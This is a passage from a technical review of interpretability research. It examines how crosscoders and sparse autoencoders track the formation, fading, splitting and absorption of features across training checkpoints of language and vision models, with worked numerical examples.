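The same reasoning covers a feature that is partly formed. Let the activations at one checkpoint contain the feature with strength s, and let n be the latent's decoder norm along the right direction. If the rest of the reconstruction is correct, the average loss over the tokens that activate the latent is

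⟨z²⟩(s − n)² + λ⟨z⟩n

where the angle brackets denote averages over those tokens. This is smallest at n = s − λ⟨z⟩/(2⟨z²⟩), or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.2 and z = 1 on every active token, n is s − 0.1. Feature strengths of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 1 then give norms of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.9. Plotted over the checkpoints, the norm rises as the feature forms and falls as it fades, which is why Ge and colleagues read the curve as the feature's history.

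The example also shows a weakness, since a feature of strength 0.05 is in the network but has a norm of zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that this kind of penalty can make a concept look unique to a fine-tuned model when the original model has it too.

The penalty adds the norms of a latent's decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating those vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. That alternative would do little to remove small leftover norms. If a latent has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint, giving it a norm of 0.1 at a second raises the sum by 0.1 but the square root by only 0.005. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum for finding latents that belong to only some layers or models.

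### Thirty-two checkpoints of two Pythia models

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They used 800 million tokens of text and 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents, and the largest for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768. Because a crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, the 98,304-latent one has about 4.8 billion weights, about 30 times as many as Pythia-160M itself. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders to only two or three checkpoints at a time and found more dead latents when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

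Ge and colleagues replaced the original penalty with one that levels off as a latent's contribution grows, so it discourages weak contributions without shrinking strong ones much. They also replaced ReLU with a gate that depends on the decoder norm. Latent i is active at checkpoint t only if z_i ‖d_i(t)‖ exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The gate helps keep latents from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints, but it leaves absent latents with small positive decoder norms instead of exact zeros. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder explained about as much of the variation in the activations as an SAE fitted to that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active latents.

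Most latents had one of two kinds of history. Initialization features exist in the untrained network, drop suddenly around step 128, recover and then slowly decay. They are the majority in the first two layers of Pythia-160M, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that token-level features are present before any learning. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and reach their highest norm at many different points afterward. Some appear abruptly and others build up gradually.

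Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. Most emergent features had lifetimes of more than 60% of the checkpoints. Early checkpoints are much closer together, so this percentage differs from the share of training time. A feature that forms at step 14,000 and lasts to the end is present for 90% of training but only 38% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can have a lifetime of at most 66%, so it must be present at nearly all later checkpoints to exceed 60%. The result suggests that most emergent features form early and rarely disappear.

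On average, a latent's decoder direction turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000. Later the directions turned more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those just after step 1,000. Matching features by decoder cosine across step 1,000 would therefore have counted many features as disappearing and many new ones as appearing. But these averages are for emergent features, whose norms before step 1,000 are mostly close to zero. A vector with almost no length adds almost nothing to the reconstruction, so the fit barely constrains its direction. Some of the apparent turn may therefore be noise.

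To find out whether complex features come later, Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features, using the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly. The scale ran from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). More complex features tended to reach their peak norm later, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.309), with peak time accounting for about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

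Three types of features in Pythia-6.9B show a clearer order. Previous-token features, which respond to the word just before the current one, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features activate when the first token of an earlier pair reappears, and they help predict the second. Most of these arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features active throughout one specific kind of context. This order fits earlier research, which found that the induction mechanism depends on the previous-token one, and Inglis's report that simpler features come first. It also doesn't depend on failed matches between dictionaries.

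Most features start late, yet the network's prediction error falls fastest in the first 1,000 steps. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the network's predictions quickly came to match how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur in text, and its error approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. They concluded that the network learns these frequencies first and forms most of its sparse features afterwards.

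They also measured how much of the activation space the features occupied. At a given checkpoint, the dimensionality of latent i is

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. A latent perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, each of two equal and opposite latents has 1/2, and each of the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon has 2/5. In these tidy arrangements the total equals the number of dimensions in use. In both Pythia models the total fell and then rose around the turning point. In the largest crosscoder it eventually reached about 70% of the layer's 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret the dip as a compression of the initialization features that made room for emergent ones.

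Ge and colleagues found the same two kinds of history and turning point near step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M models trained from different random seeds and in a reproduction of GPT-2. They found them again when they fitted the crosscoder on different text, and when they used only every other one of the original 32 checkpoints.

### Whether the norm measures presence

All these histories depend on reading the decoder norm as the strength of a feature. Ge and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a given property in an activation vector. For each latent in a 6,144-latent crosscoder, they trained one probe per checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. If the norm measures presence, the probe should make fewer errors where the norm is high. The correlation between probe error and norm averaged −0.867 across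 latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

This is good evidence because the probes use only one checkpoint's activations and do not use the decoder. It shows that the network at that checkpoint distinguished the tokens that activate the latent from other tokens, but not that the network used the distinction for anything. A correlation also does not justify any particular cutoff, such as 0.3.

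Another problem with the cutoff is that doubling a latent's codes and halving its decoder norms at every checkpoint leaves the reconstruction, the penalty and the gate unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* explains that the shape of a norm curve is therefore meaningful but its height is not. Ge and colleagues scale each curve to a maximum of 1 when they plot it, but they apply the 0.3 cutoff to the unscaled norm when they define lifetime, so two equally good fits could give the same latent different lifetimes. The heights may be roughly comparable in practice because the latents start the fit under similar conditions, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

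A feature's norm can also fall because something else in the layer has grown. In the GPT-2 model, the norms of the initialization features did not peak at the start of training as they did in Pythia. Ge and colleagues traced this to the vectors that encode each token's position, which are very long early in training. They scale all checkpoints' activations to the same average length before fitting, so long position vectors leave the other features with small norms. The norm therefore measures a feature's share of the layer's activity more than its absolute strength. This scaling could also partly explain the slow decay of initialization features in Pythia, if the emergent features took up a growing share.

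Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *fmxcoders*, where they tested crosscoders fitted across eight layers of a network. They divided the sum of each latent's decoder norms by its largest norm, which gives 8 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The average was above 7. They then removed the layers from the encoder's input one at a time and measured how much each latent's activation changed. The same ratio, calculated from these changes, was about 2. The latents had large norms in nearly every layer, but information from one or two layers largely determined when they activated.

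If checkpoint crosscoders behave the same way, a latent could get its activations from two late checkpoints and still have a large norm through most of training. The effect may be smaller, though, because Demou and colleagues' crosscoders had no penalty pushing unneeded norms towards zero. They were trained on reconstruction error alone, and the code was kept sparse by selecting the largest entries. A large norm also still means something where the encoder ignores the layer, because it shows that the layer's activations have something in common on the tokens where the latent is active. Removing one checkpoint at a time from the input of Ge and colleagues' crosscoder would show how much the problem affects training histories.

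### What the shared code assumes

A crosscoder could also misalign features by using one latent for unrelated features at different checkpoints. Ge and colleagues argue that the crosscoder's loss discourages this, because the shared code would make the latent activate for both features at every checkpoint.

In an invented example, feature A exists at 10 early checkpoints and feature B at 20 later ones. Each occurs on 100 tokens, with no overlap, and contributes a vector of length 1. A latent that represents only B removes 1 unit of squared error per token at each of B's checkpoints, or 2,000 units in total. A latent that represents both removes 3,000 units, but it also activates on A's tokens at B's checkpoints and on B's tokens at A's, which adds 3,000 units of new error. Halving the length of the decoder vectors, the best choice here, gives a net reduction of 1,500 units, which is still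 less than the 2,000 from representing only B.

The opposite mistake would be to spread one feature over several latents. Ge and colleagues argue that this wastes latents that could represent something else, though they found rare cases where successive latents represented the same concept.

They add that misaligned latents would respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and that their interpretability evaluation found no such problem. But when Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare pairs of models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they found that latents exclusive to one model tended to activate often and to have several meanings. Latents with a high norm at only a few checkpoints might have the same problem.

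The argument also applies only to features that activate on different tokens. If two features activate on the same tokens, the loss favours giving them one latent, even if they differ in other ways. For example, an untrained network can already have a token-level feature for "century", and a trained network may have learned to use the word to predict dates. A crosscoder can represent both with one latent and an unbroken norm curve. Demou and colleagues object that a standard crosscoder's loss doesn't require a latent to represent the same feature in two layers, since it scores each layer separately. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' argument if the shared code fixes only which tokens the latent activates on, so that the feature's role in the network can still change.

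Lindsey and colleagues may have found examples of this when they fitted a crosscoder with a million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two versions, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that in those cases the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way.

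A lineage is supposed to establish that a feature continues from one checkpoint to the next, but the crosscoder assumes this continuity. If a feature disappeared and the network later formed a new one for the same tokens, the norm curve would look like that of a single feature that weakened and recovered. Either could explain the drop and recovery of initialization features around step 128. Late checkpoints also help determine the code that the early decoders use, so the norm at step 512 measures how well the activations at that step fit a grouping of tokens that later checkpoints helped define.

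One way to test for this is to leave some checkpoints out of the fit and see whether the histories at the others change. *Learning to Read Out* ran this test with a different kind of crosscoder.

### Fitting the output matrix

The last step in a language model multiplies the final layer's activation vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score for a token is the dot product of its row with the activation vector, and the model predicts the tokens with the highest scores. *Learning to Read Out* fits a crosscoder to these rows to separate the development of the output matrix from that of the layers before it. In this method, called parameter-trajectory crosscoding, the crosscoder's input is a token's row at each of 32 checkpoints instead of its activation vectors. The method needs only the saved weights and no text, and it covers every token in the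 vocabulary, about 50,000 in Pythia.

A feature here is a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. Each token has one code for the feature, and the feature has one decoder vector per checkpoint. The decoder norm determines how far an activation along that direction moves the scores of the group's tokens.

The method uses Ge and colleagues' gate, which lets a feature fade while keeping its index in the dictionary. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and norms of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 at four successive checkpoints. For a token with a code of 2, the contributions (code times norm) are 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.4, so the feature is active at the two middle checkpoints. For a token with a code of 1, it is active only at the third. The feature is thus active for more tokens as its norm rises and for fewer as its norm falls. If the gate depended only on the code, the feature would be active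 for a given token at every checkpoint or at none.

The dictionaries fit well, explaining 81–92% of the variation in the rows across three Pythia models and one OLMo model, with each row using about 1–2% of the latents. To test checkpoints left out of the fitting, the researchers interpolated between the encoders and decoders of neighbouring checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, this reconstructed eight such checkpoints almost as well as the fitted ones. All eight come from step 10,000 or later, so the test does not cover the period when features change most.

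The histories were less robust. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were early-decaying, meaning strong near the start and weaker later. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary using only checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share fell to 0.02%. Cutting the main dictionary's curves off at step 256 still left 25% of features in the early-decaying group, so the missing part of the curves does not explain the drop. Including checkpoints close to initialization had changed which features the crosscoder found, and therefore the histories it assigned to the rest of training. Ge and colleagues' test with 16 checkpoints could not have revealed this effect, because taking every other checkpoint still leaves several from the first few steps.

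The mix of histories also depended on the number of latents and on the weight of the sparsity penalty:

| Model | Latents | Sparsity weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
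| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |

The two fits with sparsity weights of 1.0 and 1.8 also included an extra loss for dead latents, so the sparsity penalty may not account for the whole difference. Even so, with the same rows from the same network, almost none of the features were persistent in one fit and a large majority were in another. *Learning to Read Out* therefore treats the shares as qualitative and cautions that a latent is not necessarily one of the network's own basic units just because it has the same index at every checkpoint. Fits that differed only in their random seed agreed to within about one percentage point, so repeating a fit with new seeds would not have revealed how much the shares depend on the fit's settings.

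## Dating when a feature starts and stops mattering

Researchers can use a latent's decoder norm to estimate when a feature appears in a layer's activations. But during training, a network can represent a property before it uses it for a task, and its last layer can encode the right answer before the model outputs it. The dates researchers give for a feature's appearance and disappearance therefore depend on whether they look for it in the activations, remove it and measure how much performance drops, or wait for it to show in the model's predictions.

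### Measuring a latent's effect on a task

*Crosscoding Through Time* dates latents by their effect on subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The score for a prompt x is

m(x) = log p(wrong word | x) − log p(correct word | x)

so a higher score means a worse prediction. A latent's indirect effect (IE) is the change in this score when researchers set the latent's activation to zero:

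IE = m(x, latent removed) − m(x)

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2 and "has" 0.1, so m is −0.69. If removing a latent makes the two words equally likely, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 0.69. A positive value means the latent was helping.

Removing thousands of latents one by one would be slow, so the researchers estimated all the effects together from gradients, at ten points between each latent's actual activation and zero. They averaged the estimates over many prompts and set averages below 0.1 to zero. To compare checkpoints, they then calculated each checkpoint's share of the latent's total effect, which they call the Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE). For checkpoint c out of three, it is

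RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

One latent in Pythia-1B responds to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance". Its RelIE after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training is [0.00, 0.18, 0.82]. It had no measurable effect on agreement at the first checkpoint, and its effect at the third was about 4.6 times its effect at the second. These values don't show whether the latent helped or hurt, or how large its effects were, since effects of 0, 0.2 and 0.9 give the same shares as 0, 2 and 9. With only three checkpoints, the start of the effect can be dated only to between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

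The zero also depends on the crosscoder. Removing a latent at a checkpoint subtracts its activation times its decoder vector for that checkpoint, so a latent whose decoder vector is zero there can't have an effect. If the crosscoder's L1 penalty wrongly shrinks a latent's decoder vector to zero at an early checkpoint, RelIE will date the latent's first effect too late.

### From particular words to grammatical classes

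The researchers picked checkpoints around sharp changes in agreement accuracy or in the similarity of middle-layer activations. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so they used checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus the final one. For OLMo-1B they used checkpoints at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and for BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion. They fitted a crosscoder with 16,384 latents to the middle layer for each pair or triplet of checkpoints they compared, using 400 million tokens of text.

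To check the gradient estimates, they removed the ten most important latents for each of four agreement tasks, one at a time, and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of damage between the checkpoints had a rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for relative decoder norm. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates the quantity the test measured, so the result mainly supports the gradient estimates.

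On sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer don't…", the decoder norm's correlation with the damage was only 0.316 when the researchers compared the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens. At that stage, how strongly a latent was present was a poor guide to how much it mattered.

The most important latents changed during training. At 1 billion tokens, they included detectors for the word "woman" and for the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". By 4 billion, one responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". At the final checkpoint, they also included latents for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, even though accuracy had levelled off long before. In BLOOM, an early latent detected main verbs in English only, while a latent for named entities in six languages had 95% of its effect at the two later checkpoints. Languages written in Latin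 script shared more of their top latents by the end, but Hindi shared mostly punctuation detectors with the others.

The researchers described the latents without seeing their RelIE values, so the dates can't have influenced the descriptions. The mix of important latents shifted towards abstraction, but individual kinds of feature need not follow that trend. Latents for line breaks and first names were also specific to Pythia's final checkpoint, and they are hardly abstract. In OLMo, a latent for nouns formed from verbs had a RelIE of [1.00, 0.00, 0.00] at 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, nearly the reverse of its counterpart in Pythia.

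### Three latents that take turns

Ge and colleagues used their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M to follow agreement through training. They paired each prompt x with a version x′ that had the opposite grammatical number, such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". With m now standing for the model's preference for one verb form over the other, the attribution of latent i is

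attr_i = (z_i(x) − z_i(x′)) × ∂m/∂z_i

The first factor measures how differently the latent responds to the two prompts, and the second measures how much its activation affects the preference. By the chain rule, the second factor at checkpoint t equals d_i(t) · g(t), where d_i(t) is the latent's decoder vector and g(t) is the gradient of m with respect to the layer's activations. The code is the same at every checkpoint, apart from the gate, so a latent's attribution can change during training either because its decoder vector changes or because later layers respond differently to that direction.

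Latents for plural nouns became important first. Latent 68813, which marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk", became important next. Latents 50159 and 69636 came later and mark the ends of such phrases, 69636 more accurately. Each of these last three latents was the largest contributor to the task at different points in training. Ge and colleagues also found that removing a few tens of top latents disrupted agreement and that keeping only those latents largely preserved it, while random latents had much less effect. This confirms that the group matters, but it doesn't show how its members are related.

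The attribution curves show that one latent's contribution overtook another's, but not that the later latent replaced the earlier one by taking over its function. Replacement is plausible for 50159 and 69636, because both mark the same position and the later one is more accurate. It is less convincing for 68813, which also responds to compound subjects and could have been overtaken while still performing its own function. One test would be to remove 69636 at a late checkpoint. If 50159 then became more important, the two would be at least partly interchangeable.

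The later feature descends from the earlier one only if training produced it by modifying the earlier one. The curves don't show whether this happened, because two features that formed independently could produce the same handover.

The handover could also result from the dictionary's size. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all respond to long stretches of repeated text, each present during a different period of training. They searched for similar directions in dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 latents. At nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, one latent represented the concept, but larger dictionaries divided its history among more latents. A single lasting feature can therefore look like several features that replace one another. Comparing the directions of 50159 and 69636, and refitting the crosscoder with fewer latents, would help show whether this happened in the agreement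 task.

### Encoded before expressed

Indirect effects and attributions are both changes in the model's output, which depends on an output matrix that is itself still learning. If h is the last layer's activation vector and w is a word's row in the output matrix, the word's score is h · w. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The score can rise because the activations changed, the output matrix changed, or both did. *Learning to Read Out* separates these causes with two measurements. The paper calls information available if a linear probe can read it from h, and natively expressed if the model's own output matrix scores the correct word higher than the wrong one. It also decodes the same activations with output matrices from other checkpoints.

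On prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", a probe at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B identified the subject's number with 93% accuracy, while the model chose correctly between "are" and "is" only 50% of the time. By step 2,000, both the probe and the model were 100% accurate. The probe had scored 60% on the untrained network, so training had produced most of the information it detected. In Pythia-1B at step 512, the probe was 97% accurate and the model 50%. It is uncertain how long after the probe could detect the subject's number the model began using it to choose the verb, because verb accuracy had already risen at the next checkpoint, step 1,000.

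The output matrix learning slowly can't be the whole explanation, because none of the matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the step-512 activations either. The activations encoded grammatical number, but along a direction that didn't separate "are" from "is" in any of those matrices, so the activations had to change too. A later matrix did help with ordinary text prediction. The matrix from step 1,000 reduced the average prediction loss on step-256 activations by 1.50 nats across nine languages. In English, the main language of Pythia's training, even the best matrix reduced the loss by only 0.05 nats.

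A latent with a RelIE of zero at one billion tokens could already have carried information about subject number that the output did not yet reflect. One billion tokens is about step 512 in Pythia, when Pythia-1B encoded subject number almost perfectly but performed at chance on these prompts.

Pythia's output matrix reorganizes most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. *Learning to Read Out* locates this window by combining six measures of change in the matrix's features, including changes in norm and direction. The window hardly depended on the crosscoder's settings, unlike the shares of persistent and early-decaying features, and 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same one. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came 1–3% of the way through the main training phase, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

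To test whether the output matrix's learning speed affects these dates, the researchers trained three models with 31 million weights from the same starting point on the same text, changing only the output matrix's learning rate. The median feature in the matrix reached its highest norm at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The researchers also measured the gap between a probe and the model's output on a simpler property, how common the next word is. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates, but only by step 2,048 at the slow one.

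The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so an ability can appear in the output earlier or later with little effect on the finished model. However, each setting was run only once. The output matrix also held about 42% of these models' weights, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own sometimes lasts to the end of training. On sentences such as "The author that admires the senators likes…", the final Pythia-6.9B model chose the right verb form 75% of the time, while a probe reached 100%. A network can therefore encode information throughout training without fully reflecting it in its output.

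### When a feature stops mattering

In the crosscoder for Pythia-1B at 4 and 286 billion tokens, one latent responds to plural nouns for scientific concepts. All of its measured effect on agreement comes from the earlier checkpoint, so it seems to have stopped mattering. But the crosscoder for three checkpoints of the same model has a latent for plural nouns in technical writing whose effect comes entirely from the final checkpoint. The two latents may represent different features, or a single feature that the first crosscoder failed to track.

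A feature that has stopped affecting a task may be gone from the activations, or later layers may have stopped using it. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities with two probes, one fitted at the earlier checkpoint and one fitted afresh at the later one:

| What happened to the feature | Earlier probe | New probe | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | fails | fails | gone |
| Rotated, and later layers adjusted | fails | works | kept |
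| No longer read out | works, unless the feature also rotated | works | gone |
| Suppressed | works | works | hidden by a bias or threshold |

Real cases are often less clear, because features can also fade. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting as a change in the direction or length of a feature's vector. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and later layers read it by taking a dot product with (1, 0), which gives 1. If the vector rotates to (0, 1), the dot product is 0, but changing the readout vector to (0, 1) restores the full signal. If the vector shrinks to (0.1, 0), the dot product is 0.1. Multiplying the readout vector by ten restores the signal but also multiplies the interference from overlapping features by ten, so later layers can't always fully repair the loss caused by fading.

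Masip and colleagues looked for these changes in a vision transformer that learned to classify images in five successive tasks. They used crosscoders to follow the most important latents for each task. The latents' norms rose during their own task and later fell, while their overlap with other latents changed little. The researchers then built new classifiers from the current decoder vectors. If the network was only misreading the old features, this should have restored accuracy. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely for the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy, though a better classifier might have recovered more.

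*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found more of the old information intact. In image classifiers that had learned a second task, a linear translation of the activations restored most of the accuracy on the first task. Recovery was complete for only one of the training methods, so with the others some information was probably lost or no longer readable through a linear translation.

A new probe, however, may learn to detect the property from some other signal. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, fitting the probe only on examples of rules that fine-tuning kept and then testing it on rules that fine-tuning deleted. The probe succeeds only if the network still represents the deleted rules the same way as the kept ones. Success is therefore strong evidence that the representation survived, but failure could mean that it rotated rather than disappeared.

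In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) give the clearest demonstration of suppression. They trained small networks to compress 16 known features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features. Next, they trained the output for one feature, B, towards zero while holding the compression step fixed. Afterwards, that output barely distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. Its AUROC, the probability that an input with B scores higher than one without it, was 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring a single bias to its value before suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815.

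Tests of whether a feature has survived need to include inputs that lack it, because a larger output alone does not prove recovery. In these networks, B shared an axis with another feature, A, which pointed the opposite way. Taking the absolute value of B's hidden score increased the output, but the output responded more to A than to B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159.

Samanta and colleagues also found that a feature can weaken without any training against it. After suppression, they let the compression step change and trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0025 because B was interfering with the features that the network still had to rebuild. A linear probe then scored 0.508, as if B had been erased. A more flexible probe scored 0.718, though adding a little noise reduced this to 0.506. Some information about B had survived weakly, so a failed linear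 probe doesn't prove that a feature is gone.

These experiments involve new tasks or deliberate suppression. During ordinary pretraining, the same kinds of text keep appearing, so there is usually less pressure on the network to discard a feature. Training may rotate, refine or replace features more often than it erases them, but a decline in a latent's indirect effect isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

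A feature can also move out of the layer being studied. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compared latents across both layers and checkpoints. They applied each SAE to other layers and checkpoints, matched it with SAEs fitted there independently, and kept the higher of the two similarity scores. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a deeper one. In a study of a single layer, a feature that moved to an earlier layer could seem to have disappeared, even though the network was still computing it.

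## Splits and merges in the network and in the dictionary

When one latent at an early checkpoint corresponds to several at a later one, training may have divided a broad feature into narrower ones. But an SAE can also split a feature that has not changed in the network, because the dictionary's size and sparsity settings affect how narrow its latents are. Splits and merges appear even between two SAEs fitted to the same checkpoint.

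### Splitting with dictionary size

A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, tokens that begin with the letter L were split between latent 7112, which responded to a lowercase "l", and latent 7657, which responded to a capital "L".

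To detect such cases, they trained linear probes that could use only the k most useful latents. They counted a split if allowing one more latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score for "L" jumped when the probe could use two latents instead of one, while the score for "N" barely changed. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

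An L1 penalty does not prevent a dictionary from splitting one feature between two latents. Suppose a feature occurs on 100 tokens with strength 1. Whether one latent represents it on all 100 tokens or two latents divide them 60 to 40, each token has one active latent, so the total L1 penalty is 100. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on each latent's activations across a whole batch of tokens, equal to the square root of the sum of their squares. This added penalty is √100 = 10 for the single latent and √60 + √40 ≈ 14.1 for the pair, so the fit now favours the single latent, although the network is the same.

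### Absorption

In another Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on the token "short", even though a linear probe could read the first letter from the activations and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. The component of its decoder direction along the probe's "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly. When Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. When they first took out the component along the probe's direction, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The latent for "short" was therefore also supplying the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

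Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose the general feature ("starts with S") and the specific one ("short") have perpendicular directions g and s of length 1. On "short", the activation vector contains g + s. Two latents, one along g and one along s, reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along g + s reconstructs it just as well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. In an SAE with a top-k rule, using one latent instead of two also lets another latent be active.

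Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a toy experiment, fitting an SAE with four latents to data generated from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the general latent stopped firing wherever the specific one fired, and the specific latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. In real language models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general latents do not fire at all and a single other latent dominates.

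The text used to fit an SAE also affects absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by breaking up patterns of words that occur together in that text.

Dictionaries can also combine features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for cases where latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into one direction for fruit. They consider a penalty of λ for each active latent, k specific features active at once, and differences of size α between each specific feature and the shared direction. The single latent is the cheaper choice when

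λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The formula matches a simple comparison in which k separate latents add kλ to the loss, while one shared latent adds λ plus an error of kα². On synthetic data, it predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. With λ = 1.5 and two active features, the code with the lowest loss switches from one latent to two as α passes 0.87, so the record could show a sudden split even if training increased the differences between the features slowly.

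### How one-to-one matching records a split

Take a latent that fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens at one checkpoint. At the next, two latents share those tokens, one firing on 60 and the other on 40. If p is the share of all tokens on which the original latent fires, and q is the share for a later latent that fires only on some of the same tokens, the correlation between their on/off patterns is

r = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

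When a rare latent splits in two, its correlation with each later latent is close to the square root of the fraction of the original tokens that the later latent keeps. For a 60/40 split, the correlations are about 0.77 and 0.63. One-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.5, whether greedy or by the Hungarian algorithm, pairs the original latent with the larger part and records one survivor and one birth.

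If the latent divides into four equal parts, each part correlates with it at about 0.498. None passes the threshold, so the record shows one death and four births, even though the four new latents together cover exactly the same 100 tokens. If the parts merged instead, the record would show one survivor and one death for two latents, and four deaths and one birth for four.

Small choices of method change the outcome again. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* measures similarity without subtracting averages, and proves that the similarity between a latent and each part it splits into equals the square root of that part's share of the latent's energy. If the latent splits into four equal parts, each scores exactly 0.5, and a rule that accepts scores of at least 0.5 would record one survivor and three births.

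Stecher and colleagues also match at a threshold of 0.5, but they have no event type for a split or a merge. They count a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens, which would be 50 tokens in this example. Under that rule, the four-way split would appear as one death and no births.

Absorption is harder to notice in such a record. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. After absorption, the general latent fires on 20% of inputs, and its firing pattern still has a correlation of 0.87 with the one it had before. The specific latent fires on the same inputs as before, so its correlation is 1, but its direction has turned by 45 degrees. One-to-one matching would count both latents as surviving. A researcher who compared their firing patterns and directions could conclude that the network had narrowed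 one feature and rotated the other.

### One concept in several periods

Crosscoders remove the need to match features between checkpoints, but they can split one concept into several latents over time. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three latents for repeated text, numbered 66688, 53542 and 42307. Each appears and disappears abruptly, and their periods don't overlap. Ge and colleagues identified the same concept in crosscoders of other sizes by looking for decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and its history was split into more periods in the larger dictionaries.

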